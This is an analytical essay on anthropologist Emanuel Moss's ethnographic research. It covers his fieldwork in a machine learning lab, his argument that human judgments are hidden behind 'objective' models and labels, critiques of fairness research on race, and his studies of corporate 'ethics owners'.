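# Emanuel Moss's Ethnography of Machine Learning Practitioners and Corporate AI Ethics

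## Moss's fieldwork and what it can show

Emanuel Moss is an anthropologist who studies the people who build artificial intelligence and the companies they work for. He spent a year working inside a machine learning laboratory in Brooklyn, and he and several colleagues interviewed the people who handle ethics at large technology companies. In *The Objective Function*, his doctoral dissertation at the CUNY Graduate Center, Moss (2021) asked how machine learning gained authority in fields as different as criminal justice, medicine and music. Much of his other work is joint, including his writing on corporate ethics with Jacob Metcalf and danah boyd, and on the place of social science in AI with Mona Sloane. boyd, who founded the research institute Data & Society, also sat on his dissertation committee.

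Moss came to the subject through archaeology. Competition Policy International's *Emanuel Moss*, a biography from his doctoral years, lists earlier work as a digital and spatial information specialist on cultural heritage and environmental assessment projects. In the summer of 2014 he was volunteering as a 3D modeller on a Bronze Age dig in western Turkey. The project's database administrator, who was finishing a doctorate on ancient ceramics, told him that he hoped to run algorithms over the finds of the whole eastern Mediterranean to learn what people in the past had really been doing. Moss was startled that a trained archaeologist would defer to an algorithm on the questions he was training to answer.

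By May 2023, when Data & Society (2023) named him an affiliate, Moss had moved to Intel Labs, the chipmaker's research arm. He is still a research scientist there and also lectures in data science at the University of Virginia, according to its School of Data Science. He currently studies the evaluation of AI systems and the use of AI in high-precision work, especially chip design.

At Data & Society, Moss belonged to the AI on the Ground Initiative, which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish co-founded and led (Data & Society, *Madeleine Clare Elish*). Data & Society's *AI on the Ground* sets out the initiative's premise that nobody can fully understand the effects of AI systems without watching and talking to the people involved, from engineers and executives to the communities affected. Its researchers offer this as an alternative to speculation, though it isn't the only one, since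 an auditor can measure a system's error rates without interviewing anybody. But error rates won't explain why a hospital ignores a warning system it has paid for, and the initiative has concentrated on questions of that kind. In 2026 Data & Society had three such projects under way, on people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, on scientists who use AI tools in the laboratory, and on how evaluators build the benchmarks that make AI systems look trustworthy.

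### What there is to observe in machine learning

Moss explains machine learning with a toy problem, getting a computer to read handwritten numerals. A programmer could try to write rules, such as that a zero is a single loop, an eight is two loops, and a one is a straight line. But some people put a flag on their ones, cross their sevens, or strike through their zeros, and each habit needs another rule.

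The alternative is to collect many images of numerals and label each with the correct numeral. The computer guesses, compares its guess with the label, and adjusts its internal pattern of light and dark zones until it guesses correctly often enough, perhaps 97% of the time for reading checks. Practitioners call this supervised learning. Without the labels, the computer could still sort the images into about ten groups, but it could not identify which group contained the sevens.

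The objective function, the mathematical expression that training minimises or maximises, guides the adjustment. Here it would measure how far the guesses are from the labels. Even in this small example, people have made several decisions before any computing starts. They chose the images, decided that a doubtful squiggle was a one and not a seven, and settled on 97%. Moss's research is largely about decisions like these and what happens to them afterwards. He uses "machine intelligence" as a collective name for machine learning, data science and artificial intelligence as people practise them, and does not mean that machines have a kind of intelligence comparable with ours.

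Moss's method is ethnography, the study of a group by spending long periods among its members, observing, taking part and interviewing. Taking part is called participant observation, and it means doing the group's work while studying it. The interviews are mostly semi-structured, so the interviewer brings a list of topics but also follows up on unexpected answers.

The term "sociotechnical" also appears throughout this work. *Controlling Context* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a sociotechnical system as one with social and technical components, neither of which fully determines how the whole behaves. For example, a bank's check-reading system includes the trained model, the clerk who deals with the checks the model rejects, and the manager who decided how many rejections were acceptable.

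### Twenty-one months in the field

The dissertation is based on twenty-one months of fieldwork between 2017 and 2019. To gain access, Moss went to product launches and recruiting events, read message boards, and applied for jobs he says he was only marginally qualified for. One application led to an offer to become a "technical writing intern" at an applied machine learning laboratory. He uses pseudonyms for the laboratory, which he calls Over the Horizon, and for its staff.

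Two founders, "Hanah" and "Markus", ran Over the Horizon with two full-time researchers, two part-time researchers, a designer, a sales lead, a lawyer, an administrator and several interns. It published reports, built prototypes to show clients what new techniques could do, and advised large companies whose own data teams were too small to do research. During his twelve months there, Moss first wrote short items for the weekly newsletter and summaries of academic papers, then interviewed the inventors of new techniques, and eventually wrote whole chapters of the laboratory's reports. He also took notes in client meetings and helped run workshops on data strategy.

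This let him see the work before anyone had tidied it up for an audience. He could watch researchers label and clean data, choose a technique, train a model and build it into a product. He also heard their conversations between these tasks. Once, Markus and a colleague came downstairs from a sales call with a maker of turbine parts, excited about how much money airlines could save if a model predicted which engine parts were about to fail. As far as Moss knew, neither had ever worked in aerospace. No published report would contain that exchange, and it is good evidence of how readily these researchers applied their tools to other people's fields.

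Moss then found other field sites through the laboratory. Several of its researchers had studied or taught at data science "bootcamps", short courses outside the universities, and their introductions gave him more access than open houses had. At the bootcamps he could see what newcomers learn to regard as proper practice. At conferences, including the large machine learning meetings of 2018 in Stockholm and Montreal, he heard formal papers and informal talk about unsolved problems, and he learned which venues practitioners trust and how a technique becomes respectable.

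For a second phase, Moss moved to San Francisco, where he kept attending meetups and workshops and conducted long interviews. Some were with "ethics owners", the employees responsible for ethics across a company's teams. Colleagues from Data & Society joined some of the interviews, often by video while Moss sat in the room, and he found that interviewing in pairs drew out answers he might not have got alone. Visiting in person also let him see the offices and the sign-in rituals, but an afternoon on a corporate campus gave him much less contact than a year at a desk in Brooklyn. His account of the large companies' inner workings therefore depends far more on what employees chose to tell him than his account of the laboratory, which he mostly observed himself.

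### Tracing a system back to its labels

Moss also developed a method of his own, which he calls tracing the secret life of algorithms. He adapted it from the linguistic anthropologists Michael Silverstein and Greg Urban, who studied how speech becomes a text that people can quote and reuse in other settings. Moss treats data the same way. Somebody records an event under a category, and later users take the record as given.

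The tracing runs backwards. A finished product depends on a model, the model on training data, and the training data on whoever collected it and the instructions they followed. There may also be a benchmark, a standard dataset for measuring performance, with its own collectors and instructions. Moss follows each link to its source, which in practice meant long hours hunting for datasets that a paper mentioned only in passing. With the numeral reader, the trail would lead from the bank's software to the person who decided what to call the doubtful squiggle. In the systems he examined it often led to online workers who label data for a fee per item, and whose everyday understanding of a word or a face then passed into the model as fact. (Moss builds his idea of "data performances", analyses that help to create the categories they claim to measure, largely on traces of this kind.)

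A trace requires documents, which limits where the method can be used. At Over the Horizon, Moss could watch the links being made, and academic researchers usually publish theirs. But technology companies mostly keep their datasets and models proprietary and show the records only to employees and contractors. The method therefore works best on a consultancy's prototypes and on published research, and worst on the commercial products that affect the most people. Moss acknowledges this obstacle. When he extends a conclusion from the traced systems to the industry's products, he is arguing by analogy, plausibly in many cases, but without having seen the data.

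### How far the evidence reaches

A study like this can be judged against the criteria in *Key points for an ethnography of AI*, by van Voorst and Ahlin (2024), two anthropologists at the University of Amsterdam. They worried that AI researchers' growing enthusiasm for ethnography would produce distorted results if people adopted the label without the discipline. They ask for committed fieldwork, even if it is brief, for trust between researcher and participants, and for attention to data that are subtle, ambiguous or "absent-present", meaning roughly things that matter in a scene but go unmentioned.

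Moss clearly meets the demand for commitment. The evidence that people trusted him is good for the laboratory, where colleagues gave him report chapters to write and helped him gain access elsewhere, but weaker for the San Francisco interviews. His main strength is arguably his attention to what people leave unsaid. He noticed, for instance, that researchers set data cleaning apart from "real" research, and that they appealed to intuition while presenting results as if the data had produced them unaided. These interpretations are also the hardest to check, because the field notes are private and the people are anonymous. Another scholar can go back to the published papers and datasets that Moss analyses, but not to the conversations.

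None of the Amsterdam conditions addresses the bigger worry, which is whether Moss picked a typical place to study. The laboratory's line of business matters more here than its size. Over the Horizon made its money by persuading companies that machine learning was worth buying, and Moss describes it as part of an industry-wide effort to build a market. A researcher can see a great deal there of how machine learning acquires authority, perhaps more than in a bank's fraud detection team, where the buyer is already convinced. The bootcamps and conferences broaden the evidence, and so does the fact that practitioners everywhere share many of the same textbooks, datasets and software packages. But Moss reached several of those sites through his colleagues at the laboratory, so they are not independent checks on what he saw there.

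He was also an employee. The laboratory built its reputation partly through newsletters and reports he helped write, so he produced a little of what he was studying. Anthropologists accept this as part of participant observation, and he could hardly have learned how a report takes shape by reading finished ones. Moss writes candidly that he had to act like a stranger and feign ignorance so that people would explain what they took for granted, while sharing the race, gender and class of those whose presence in such offices nobody questions. His account does not show what someone without those advantages would have noticed.

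The fieldwork ended about three years before chatbots built on large language models reached the market in late 2022. The researchers at Over the Horizon typically trained a model for a particular task on data they could inspect. Many people who apply AI today instead give instructions and documents to a general-purpose model that another company has trained. In their case, Moss's trace would stop at the company that supplied the model.

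His later work at Intel fills part of the gap. Moss and colleagues interviewed seventeen hardware and software engineers at a large chip company about their use of generative AI. The researchers expected accuracy to be the engineers' chief concern. Seven engineers had opinions about it, but none saw inaccuracy as a reason to avoid the tools, because code review, testing and design verification were already in place to catch mistakes. More engineers complained that the tools misread the documents supplied to them (eleven) or gave answers too generic to use (nine).

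This finding is surprising and useful, but the researchers selected only heavy users, people who had generated more than 500,000 tokens, or fragments of text, in the previous thirty days. An engineer who had given up on the tools because of their errors would not have qualified. All five researchers worked for Intel, and they evidently interviewed their own company's staff, since one category in their tally of complaints is "Intel-specific language." The habits they recorded are also dated. Engineers described giving the chatbot ten or twenty lines of code at a time, whereas coding agents now take on far longer jobs. And because the interviews concern people who use models, they can't show whether the builders of today's models work as Markus and his colleagues did.

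Ethnography is good at establishing how a practice works. If Moss watches researchers settle a disputed label by convenience and then sees the label treated as a fact, he has shown that this can happen and by what steps. A single well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that the data alone decided the result. Ethnography can't establish how common the practice is, because that would require a sample of laboratories chosen without regard to who knew whom and a way to count how often the practice occurs. Moss often writes about "applied machine learning researchers" in general, and these statements are best read as hypotheses about the profession based on the part of it he knew.

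Moss's claims about society warrant more caution than those about the laboratory. He concludes that machine intelligence preserves the power of the courts, hospitals and banks that adopt it. He may be right, and he draws on other scholars' research into such institutions, but he did no fieldwork in them himself.

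## How practitioners turn judgments into objective results

In the spring of 2018, the staff of Over the Horizon, the laboratory where Moss worked, met to choose their next project. They wanted a product that would show off multi-task learning, a technique for training one model to do two or more jobs at once, and they could choose almost any jobs. Markus said that "your objective function is subjective," and that the more fully they described what they wanted, the more of the remaining work they could automate. Moss notes that Markus said this without irony, apparently seeing no conflict between researchers making up the goal and clients trusting the result as objective. Much of Moss's dissertation tries to explain how people in the same office could believe that the goal was subjective and the result objective.

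### Where people choose

In supervised learning the objective function is usually the average loss over the labelled examples:

L = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x₁ is the first example (a tweet, say), y₁ is its label, f is the model, and f(x₁) is the model's prediction. The loss, ℓ, assigns a penalty to each wrong prediction. Training adjusts the numbers inside f to make L as small as possible.

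The computer does the minimising, but people supply what goes into the formula. They choose the target, y. Moss gives the example of researchers ranking prisoners by the danger they would pose on parole. The researchers have no data on danger itself, but they do have records of who was arrested again, so they use re-arrest as the target, although race affects who gets re-arrested. As with the numeral reader, people also choose the examples and their labels.

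Choosing a loss function involves a judgment about which errors matter, even though it looks purely technical. Suppose two models predict star ratings for four films. The first is off by one star on every film. The second gets three films exactly right and misses the fourth by three stars. If every miss counts equally, regardless of size, the second model scores better, with one mistake against four. If errors are squared, the first model scores better, with an average of 1 against 2.25. Netflix used a squared measure when it offered $1 million for better predictions of its customers' ratings, and so decided in advance that one bad miss could matter more than several small ones.

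*An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (2020), a technical memo, takes a stricter position than Markus did, though it allows that a single simple objective may be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner. *Subjective functions* (2025) proposes that a learning agent generate its own objectives from a higher-order function that depends on the agent's internal state. Its worked example of such a function is expected prediction error. With a design like this, programmers might no longer choose many of the agent's particular goals, but somebody would still have decided that the agent should pursue prediction error.

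### Letting the data speak

Moss uses the term "naïve empiricism" for the view that data speak for themselves, without theory or interpretation. He took the phrase from debates in archaeology and found the plainest example of the view in a 2008 article by Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, who told readers to throw out theories of human behaviour because, with enough data, "the numbers speak for themselves." Practitioners also had a more respectable precedent, a 2001 article by the statistician Leo Breiman, and sent Moss copies of it. Breiman contrasted statisticians who start from assumptions about how their data arose with those who treat that process as unknown and judge a method by how well it predicts. He sided with the second group.

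Moss's own observations suggest that nobody at the laboratory believed, at least while working, that data need no interpretation. The researchers constantly asked one another for their intuitions about a poor result and were as pleased to see an intuition refuted as confirmed, which is close to ordinary hypothesis testing.

Practitioners left their intuitions out when they presented their work. At one bootcamp, Moss watched a trainee reshape shopping data and adjust a software package through laborious trial and error. The trainee's slide for a prospective employer showed an icon for the data, an arrow to a box with the software's name, and arrows from the box to the results. Naïve empiricism describes that slide well. Moss sometimes writes as if it were also the researchers' philosophy, but his evidence for that is weaker.

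### When analysis helps to make the category

In data performance, an analysis helps create the category it is said only to measure. This is the more original and more contestable idea. Moss draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people can do things by speaking. For example, a registrar who pronounces a couple married creates the marriage rather than reporting it. Moss also draws on the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, for whom a concept gets a definite meaning only in relation to the apparatus used to measure it.

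This claim is stronger than the familiar one that data can be biased. If a manufacturer's records leave out its oldest engines, a model trained on them may underestimate failures. Better records would fix that, because there is a true failure rate to find. Moss is mostly interested in cases that have no such answer. For example, a tabloid in an American supermarket differs from one on a British newsstand, and collecting more articles would not establish which is the real tabloid.

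His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A word such as "tabloid" or "positive" has several meanings, and people usually tell from the setting which one applies.
2. Whoever labels the data has to settle on one of them.
3. Training adjusts the model to reproduce that one.
4. The researchers present the output as a finding about tabloids, or about feelings, and their audience no longer sees the earlier decision.

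The first three steps are hard to dispute for words like these. The fourth is a claim about what researchers say and what their audiences take away, so it needs evidence from particular cases.

### Tabloids and broadsheets

The 2018 project's product predicted which section a newspaper article belonged to, such as politics or sports, and whether it came from a tabloid or a broadsheet. The researchers downloaded tens of thousands of articles from newspaper websites and used the papers' own section names as labels. But one paper had "Lifestyle" where another had "Life & Arts," and nobody was sure whether "Entertainment" meant the same as "Gossip." The researchers also asked whether the difference between tabloids and broadsheets was "real, or just in our heads." The project's leader thought perhaps the researchers shouldn't decide this themselves, and they turned to media scholarship for a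 definition.

Visitors to the finished website could pick a recent headline and see both predictions. The site coloured each word to show which section it pushed the result towards. Visitors could also switch between a tabloid "lens" and a broadsheet one. Through the broadsheet lens, the words "centerpiece" and "cut" pushed one politics story towards business.

Moss argues that this display made a loose, local distinction look concrete, in large part because the model was accurate. If a model can tell two kinds of newspaper apart, it seems true almost by definition that two kinds exist. He has good evidence for the labelling step, since he heard the researchers worry about it. In a post for CaMP Anthropology, he acknowledges that the researchers in this laboratory were unusually reflective about their work, and that he would otherwise probably have missed much of the process.

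Moss's evidence about the audience is much weaker. He did not study how visitors received the prototype, so he can't show that anybody left with a firmer idea of what a tabloid is. The researchers only hoped that people would find the output interesting and make their own sense of it. Accurate predictions could also have come from a model learning each paper's house style, because the researchers sorted whole newspapers into the two types. A test on newspapers absent from the training data would have helped to settle this, but Moss describes no such test.

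### Feelings and relationships in text

At a communications firm Moss calls Eleventy, the data scientists' system collected tweets mentioning clients' or competitors' brands and sent them to online workers, who rated each one on a scale from negative to positive. Software converted the ratings into numbers between −5 and +5 and drew charts for executives' slides. Moss argues that by then the tweet writer's feeling had become a property of the text, and nobody looking at the chart would think of the worker who had guessed at it. In other systems, the people making the judgments are even harder to see, because researchers score only a small set of words by hand and software extends the scores to thousands of others according to how close together the words appear.

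In a hypothetical example, annotators label 100 tweets as positive or negative, and a model matches their labels on 90. The firm reports 90% accuracy, but when the people who wrote the tweets are asked what they meant, they agree with only 70 of the annotators' labels.

How often the model agrees with the authors depends on which ten tweets it labels differently from the annotators. If the annotators misread all ten, the model is right about those ten and about the 70 they read correctly, which makes 80. If the annotators read all ten correctly, the model is right about only 60. The true figure could be anywhere from 60 to 80, and the 90% score doesn't show where, because the firm calculated it from the annotators' labels alone. A "better" model that matched the annotators on all 100 tweets would agree with the authors on exactly 70, which might be fewer than the current model does.

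Eleventy's clients could reply that they care more about how a tweet comes across than about what its author felt. In that case, strangers are the right people to ask. A chart headed "how strangers rated these tweets" would have been accurate, though harder to sell. Moss's criticism therefore applies more to the chart's heading than to its numbers.

Moss found a similar shift in meaning within a single conference paper by Choi and colleagues (2020). They started from the idea that ten dimensions, including trust, power, romance and conflict, describe human relationships, and trained models to detect these in conversation. Their data included Reddit comments, film dialogue and 287,098 emails between employees of the energy company Enron. Online workers read sentences and chose the dimensions they thought each conveyed. The researchers planted test sentences with known answers and banned workers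 who got 40% or more of them wrong. This was sensible quality control, but it also meant that one reading of each test sentence counted as correct and workers who read it differently risked losing the job.

When Choi and colleagues described their method, they carefully wrote that the model could learn the "perceived nature of a social tie." Moss shows that in their later discussion they drop the word "perceived" and describe the dimensions as building blocks of social interaction that software can detect in potentially any text. This is his best evidence for the fourth step because other scholars can compare the passages.

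The study detected very little romance in the emails of 9,706 Enron employees. Moss doubts that a company of that size had so little, and points out that people at work usually know their employer may be monitoring their email. The result may fairly describe what the employees wrote to each other, but it is a poor guide to their relationships, and the change of wording can hide that difference.

### Race in fairness research

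Algorithmic fairness is research into making predictions that do not disadvantage particular groups, usually while giving up as little accuracy as possible. Interest grew after ProPublica reported in 2016 on a system that scored defendants in Broward County, Florida. The system overestimated the risk of re-arrest for Black defendants and underestimated it for white ones, although its developer said that race was not an input.

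Moss objects that many proposed remedies treat race and sex as fixed, yes-or-no attributes. Some papers replace the groups with colours, red for the majority and blue for the minority, so that the mathematics works regardless of who the groups are or what has happened to them. Others estimate what a decision would have been if the person's sex had been different. Moss follows the scholars Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann in replying that nobody can change a person's sex and leave the rest of their life as it was.

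Moss's main case is InclusiveFaceNet, which Ryu, Adam and Mitchell presented at a 2018 workshop in Stockholm that Moss attended. They wanted software that detects facial attributes, such as a smile, to work well across racial groups. They first trained a network to predict a person's race from a photograph, then had it use what it had learned to help detect the attributes. Moss reports that it did better on many attributes than a network that wasn't trained on race.

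Moss traced the racial labels back to an earlier project, in which online workers looked at pictures of nearly 2,000 film actors and assigned each to a racial category based on the US census. Two workers judged each actor. They disagreed in nearly 400 cases, about one in five, and the researchers settled those themselves. The network had therefore learned to reproduce people's quick judgments about actors' appearance. Moss argues that the gains in accuracy reflect shared habits of seeing and are not evidence that race is biological. He also notes that the gains were greatest for attributes with a history in racist caricature, including "big lips," "big nose" and "narrow eyes."

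This explanation is convincing for noses and lips, because somebody had to decide which noses counted as big and might well have applied different standards to faces they saw as belonging to different races. It is less convincing for smiles, where the network also improved. The network may have learned real visual differences among the photographs, though extra training on faces of any kind might also have helped. Neither possibility implies that humanity divides biologically into census categories. But Moss admits that the biological claim is an unstated corollary of the paper, so his argument is stronger when he says the results can't support the claim than when he treats it as something the researchers asserted.

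A practical reply to Moss's wider criticism is that nobody can detect a disparity without sorting people into groups. A lender that approves 60 of every 100 applicants can't tell from that figure whether it approves 80% of one group and 40% of another. Moss agrees with this more than his harsher passages suggest. When a client of Over the Horizon proposed to avoid discrimination by collecting no data on race or gender, Moss asked how the company would know it had succeeded. He also grants that computational methods make unequal effects easier to demonstrate.

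The criticism therefore has to be narrower. An auditor can record race as a fact about how society classifies somebody without assuming that a camera could detect it from their face. In *Gender Shades*, their 2018 audit of commercial facial analysis systems, Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin type instead of race because they considered racial labels unstable. They found that the systems failed especially often on darker-skinned women. Moss contends that adding a racial label afterwards, even just to measure bias, reinforces the idea that race is an inborn trait, but he offers no evidence that an audit has had this effect on anybody. His objection is much stronger against InclusiveFaceNet, whose designers built a system to assign race.

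### What a correct prediction is evidence of

Practitioners can also reply that their models work. If annotators had labelled newspapers or tweets by tossing a coin, no model could predict the labels on new examples better than chance. Accurate predictions on new data are therefore evidence that a category corresponds to something real. Moss doesn't really answer this objection, since he is mostly interested in how accuracy persuades people.

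The source of the new labels determines what the category tracks. If the same sort of annotator labels the new tweets, success shows that annotators are consistent. Success shows much more if the label records an event that would have happened whatever anyone called it, such as a turbine part breaking, though somebody may have to decide how much wear counts as a failure. The engine parts that excited Markus are therefore a poor example of data performance.

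Moss writes that in a sense all machine intelligence consists of data performances, and in the conference paper *Natural Histories of Machine Intelligence* (Moss 2022) he again proposed extending his analysis of language to other kinds of data. Yet in the dissertation he concedes that the process doesn't drastically change handwritten numerals or the game of Go. That concession rules out the universal claim, but not the more modest claim that data performance is a matter of degree, considerable for sentiment and slight for turbine parts.

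An analysis changes a category in the wider world only if people also act on the results. Moss's best example, Google's PageRank algorithm, does not come from his fieldwork. PageRank uses the links between web pages to estimate each page's importance. People see the highly ranked pages first and link to them, and website owners redesign their pages to climb the ranking, so the ranking changes what it measures. Credit scores work in a similar way when people rearrange their finances to raise their scores. Moss has no comparable evidence for the newspaper prototype, and he accepts that the study of relationships may have affected nobody beyond its specialist readers.

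Moss's simpler claim is that people's judgments enter throughout the work and that finished products tend to hide them. This claim doesn't depend on data performance, and it has some support from outside his fieldwork. *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl's laboratory ethnography of computer vision, describes how scientists coordinate expertise and effort to make models work in new settings, even when they start with a model that someone else has trained.

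## How companies assign responsibility for ethics

When journalists and researchers exposed the judgments hidden in AI products, as ProPublica did with the Florida risk scores, technology companies had to decide who would answer for those judgments. By 2018 the industry also faced public anger over Cambridge Analytica's role in the American presidential election and the Brexit referendum, and over tools it was developing for the battlefield. Several large companies gave employees the job of dealing with such problems. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) called these employees "ethics owners" in *Owning Ethics*. In Silicon Valley, "owning" a project means being responsible for it across the company, usually by getting other people to do their part.

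One ethics owner interviewed for the research worked for a company that sells software to other businesses. She gave conference talks, ran workshops for people with similar jobs, reviewed products, and turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into practical guidelines for screening out customers. She also spent a fair amount of her paid time criticising her own industry.

The ethics owner's role overlaps with those of company lawyers, public relations staff and corporate social responsibility teams. Lawyers can start from statutes and established procedures, but ethics owners had no equivalent, and one of them defined ethics as whatever regulation doesn't cover. Public relations staff try to deflect criticism, whereas ethics owners have to change how the company works in response to it. Corporate social responsibility usually means good works alongside the main business, such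 as applying AI to conservation, while ethics owners deal with the harm that the main business might do.

In practice the roles were hard to separate. "Ethics owner" is the researchers' own label for a function, and they decided who performed it. Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), an account of a talk by Moss and Metcalf at the university's AI institute, lists heads of legal and policy teams among the interviewees. Moss excludes Tristan Harris, although his title at Google was "design ethicist," because Harris worked on product design, not company procedures.

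### Seventeen interviews

Metcalf and colleagues interviewed seventeen people from companies that had more than 1,000 employees and headquarters or sizeable offices in California. Two were outspoken employees without supervisory duties, and the others led teams or held senior posts that included some responsibility for ethics. Most had a strong background in computer science. The researchers also drew on their own fieldwork, including meetings where ethics owners compared their experiences.

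*Ethics Owners* (Moss and Metcalf, 2020), the longer report that followed, probably gives a fuller account of the same interviews, though it may have used a larger sample. Stanford HAI's abstract of the same talk, *HAI Weekly Seminar with Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf* (2020), mentions interviews with "dozens" of ethics owners. But in his dissertation a year later, Moss gives the number as seventeen and cites both publications for it. Seventeen is therefore the safer figure, and the report shouldn't count as a second study confirming the first.

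The sample consists of people who were promoting ethics. It doesn't include the product managers they met with, who might have described the same meetings differently.

### How harm changes meaning inside a firm

Moss imagines a company deciding whether to work on autonomous weapons. Its lawyers might ask what the company would be liable for. Product safety staff might define injury narrowly and estimate its likelihood and severity. Public relations staff might use surveys or focus groups to find out how the contract would affect the company's reputation. Each department has its own measure of success, and its staff turn the question into one they can answer with that measure.

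If the weapon worked as designed and killed a bystander whose family could not sue, the lawyers might find no liability, the safety staff no malfunction, and the public relations staff no problem unless the press took an interest. No department would have to take the death into account, even if it was the main reason outsiders objected to the contract.

The weapons example is hypothetical, and Moss has less to say about real decisions. He quotes an ethics owner who said the work was never really about "the ethical" but about "the mechanics and politics." The remark describes this person's work in general in the dissertation, but the same words describe a single negotiation over a prospective client in the 2019 paper, which is much weaker evidence of how companies usually decide.

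Shortly before the 2020 report, Moss and Metcalf wrote *Too Big a Word*, a Data & Society essay that distinguishes four things people call ethics: moral justice, corporate values, legal risk and compliance. Critics outside a company are mostly talking about justice. They may ask whether a gig-economy business is morally justifiable at all, and Moss and Metcalf think a company's own staff are least equipped to answer such questions. The meanings can also conflict. For example, treating a disadvantaged group differently is a straightforward way to correct a biased algorithm, but it might be illegal.

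### Meritocracy, technical fixes and the market

Metcalf and colleagues argue that ethics owners work within three "logics," assumptions so common in the industry that people use them to justify most of what it does.

Meritocracy is the belief that success reflects ability, and that people who are good at one hard thing will be good at others. Interviewees spoke of hiring "the best people" and trusted engineers to judge the ethical stakes of what they built. Moss heard many accounts of teams gathering before a launch to "think really hard" about what could go wrong. In Marketplace's *Tech companies should make it someone’s job to think about ethics*, he pointed out that this is difficult when the people at risk live very differently from the team. Meritocracy also gives companies a reason to dismiss legislators who don't understand the technology, and to blame an individual employee when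 a product does harm.

Technological solutionism is the belief that social problems have technical solutions. A senior management consultant said there would be no issue with an AI system if its data were good and somebody had checked it for fairness. Other interviewees, encouraged by the success of checklists in aviation and surgery, wanted toolkits and checklists. But unlike pilots, who agree on what a crash is, people arguing over facial recognition may not agree on what counts as a failure. Moss replied in the Stanford talk that many of the most intractable social effects come from products that work exactly as intended.

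Market fundamentalism is the belief that the market sets the limits of what a company can do. A research leader said that if an ethics procedure added no value, people "literally won't do it, because they don't have to." An executive worried that following rules that didn't yet exist would put the company at a disadvantage. Some interviewees treated the duty to shareholders as an ethical value in its own right.

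The remarks about the market can also easily be read as descriptions of how companies behave. Someone who says that colleagues will ignore a costly procedure may be right about the company without thinking that the market ought to decide. Some interviewees wanted regulation because they thought the market was producing the wrong results, and one engineer said flatly that the industry is not the meritocracy it claims to be.

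The 2019 paper allows for people like her, since it describes ethics only as "at risk" of being absorbed by these assumptions. By 2021 Moss was writing that ethics owners cannot conceive of their work outside these assumptions, a claim his own interviews contradict.

### Two predicted failures

Metcalf and colleagues predicted that ethics procedures could backfire by making mishaps seem normal. They took the idea from Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger. Vaughan found that NASA engineers and managers had followed their risk procedures responsibly, and in doing so had learned to carry on despite repeated evidence that something was wrong. In a technology company, reviewers might approve a system that wrongly locks 1 in 1,000 users out of their accounts. A rate of 2 in 1,000 might then seem like a small change the next year, as might 4 in 1,000 the year after. NASA at least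 had a clear idea of the losses it would not tolerate, including loss of life, while the technology companies had no such formal boundary.

The researchers also predicted "blinkered isomorphism," in which companies copy one another and develop the same blind spots. Companies learn about ethics largely from other companies' public scandals. They rarely hear about products that rivals decided not to launch, because rivals don't publicise those decisions. As a result, they prepare for scandals like the last one and overlook everyday harm. One engineer told the researchers that in some cases the appearance of effort matters more than results.

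Seventeen interviews from one period could not confirm either prediction. A researcher would have to follow the same company's decisions for several years to see standards slip, and compare what several companies had missed to find shared blind spots.

### Six tensions in the job

The 2020 report describes six tensions that ethics owners have to manage and can't expect to resolve:

- between their personal ethics and their duties to the company
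- between limiting harm and benefiting users, since harm reduction is easier to argue for
- between selling to consumers and selling to other businesses, which call for different practices
- between effects they can measure and effects they can't
- between users and people who don't use the product
- between the details of a particular case and methods that work on a large scale

Results are hard to measure partly because success can mean that nothing happens. If an ethics owner persuades a team to drop a feature that would have revealed people's home addresses, the harassment this prevents won't appear on any chart. The team's rewards, however, depend on launches, clicks and revenue. At nearly every meeting of ethics owners that the researchers attended, someone raised the problem of how to include a measure of ethics in staff reviews. Such a measure might help, but it would be a proxy,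 as re-arrest is for danger, and staff could improve the number without reducing the harm.

People who don't use a company's product barely appear in its data. Moss gives the example of a ride-hailing company, which can see how a change affects its passengers but knows very little about people in the same neighbourhoods who rely on public transport. If the service drew so many passengers off the buses that the city cut a route, some of the stranded passengers would start hailing cars, and the company would see only growth in ridership.

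Technology companies are good at building something once and using it everywhere, but this causes trouble because harm depends on circumstances. A social media company can review its moderation rules rigorously and still treat people unfairly if moderators apply the same rule to an insult and to a victim quoting it. In *The Ethics Owners* (2021), a summary of the report, Fancy explains that ethics owners can borrow from medical research ethics, business ethics and professional codes, but none of these fits the job completely.

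### When criticism becomes procedure

In his dissertation, Moss uses these observations to argue more broadly that companies absorb criticism by turning it into their own procedures. When an outsider asks whether a company should be doing something at all, the company passes the question to an ethics owner, who converts it into a checklist, a review or a fairness test that product teams can follow. The teams complete it, and the company decides whether the result is good enough. The products may well improve, but the people who build and sell them still decide what counts as an ethical problem and when they have solved it.

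Moss thinks the same of the outside boards that a few companies set up, such as Facebook's oversight board and Google's short-lived AI ethics board. In his view, these companies handed over responsibility for some decisions but kept control of the products.

Towards the end of his fieldwork, Moss and a co-author joined the expert panel at a "data ethics salon" in the executive meeting rooms of one of Silicon Valley's largest companies. A human rights consultancy suggested that companies adopt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in place of their own principles. The host company was building ethics incentives into employees' pay and training social scientists to talk to machine learning researchers. One presentation covered free software that checks for racial or gender bias and blurs licence plates in photographs. Over the three hours, the other participants encouraged Moss and his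 co-author to share what they had learned about ethics owners. Moss saw their findings turn into "insights" and "takeaways," the same things he had seen researchers extract from datasets early in his fieldwork.

Moss found this partly encouraging, since developers do need to respond to criticism, but also "profoundly unsettling." The scene is good evidence of how people at the salon talked, but he doesn't report what the host company did with the findings, which matters more to the thesis.

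In the Stanford talk, he also recommended such meetings, citing salons as a model of trust because employees can speak frankly there without first consulting the press office. *Too Big a Word* goes further and argues that the critics' larger aims probably cannot be achieved without internal procedures. Together, these works suggest that Moss considers procedures necessary but objects to leaving companies in sole charge of them.

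### Whether the thesis could be wrong

A sceptic could object that the thesis fits any response a company makes to its critics. If the company ignores them, it is seen as unaccountable, and if it does what they ask, it is seen as having co-opted them.

Moss would probably say the test is whether outsiders can force a change. He describes machine intelligence as resistant to accountability from outside its own practices, meaning that an independent body can assign responsibility for harm. A company choosing to adopt a critic's checklist would therefore fit his thesis, but it would count against the thesis if a court, a regulator or the people affected forced a company to withdraw a profitable product.

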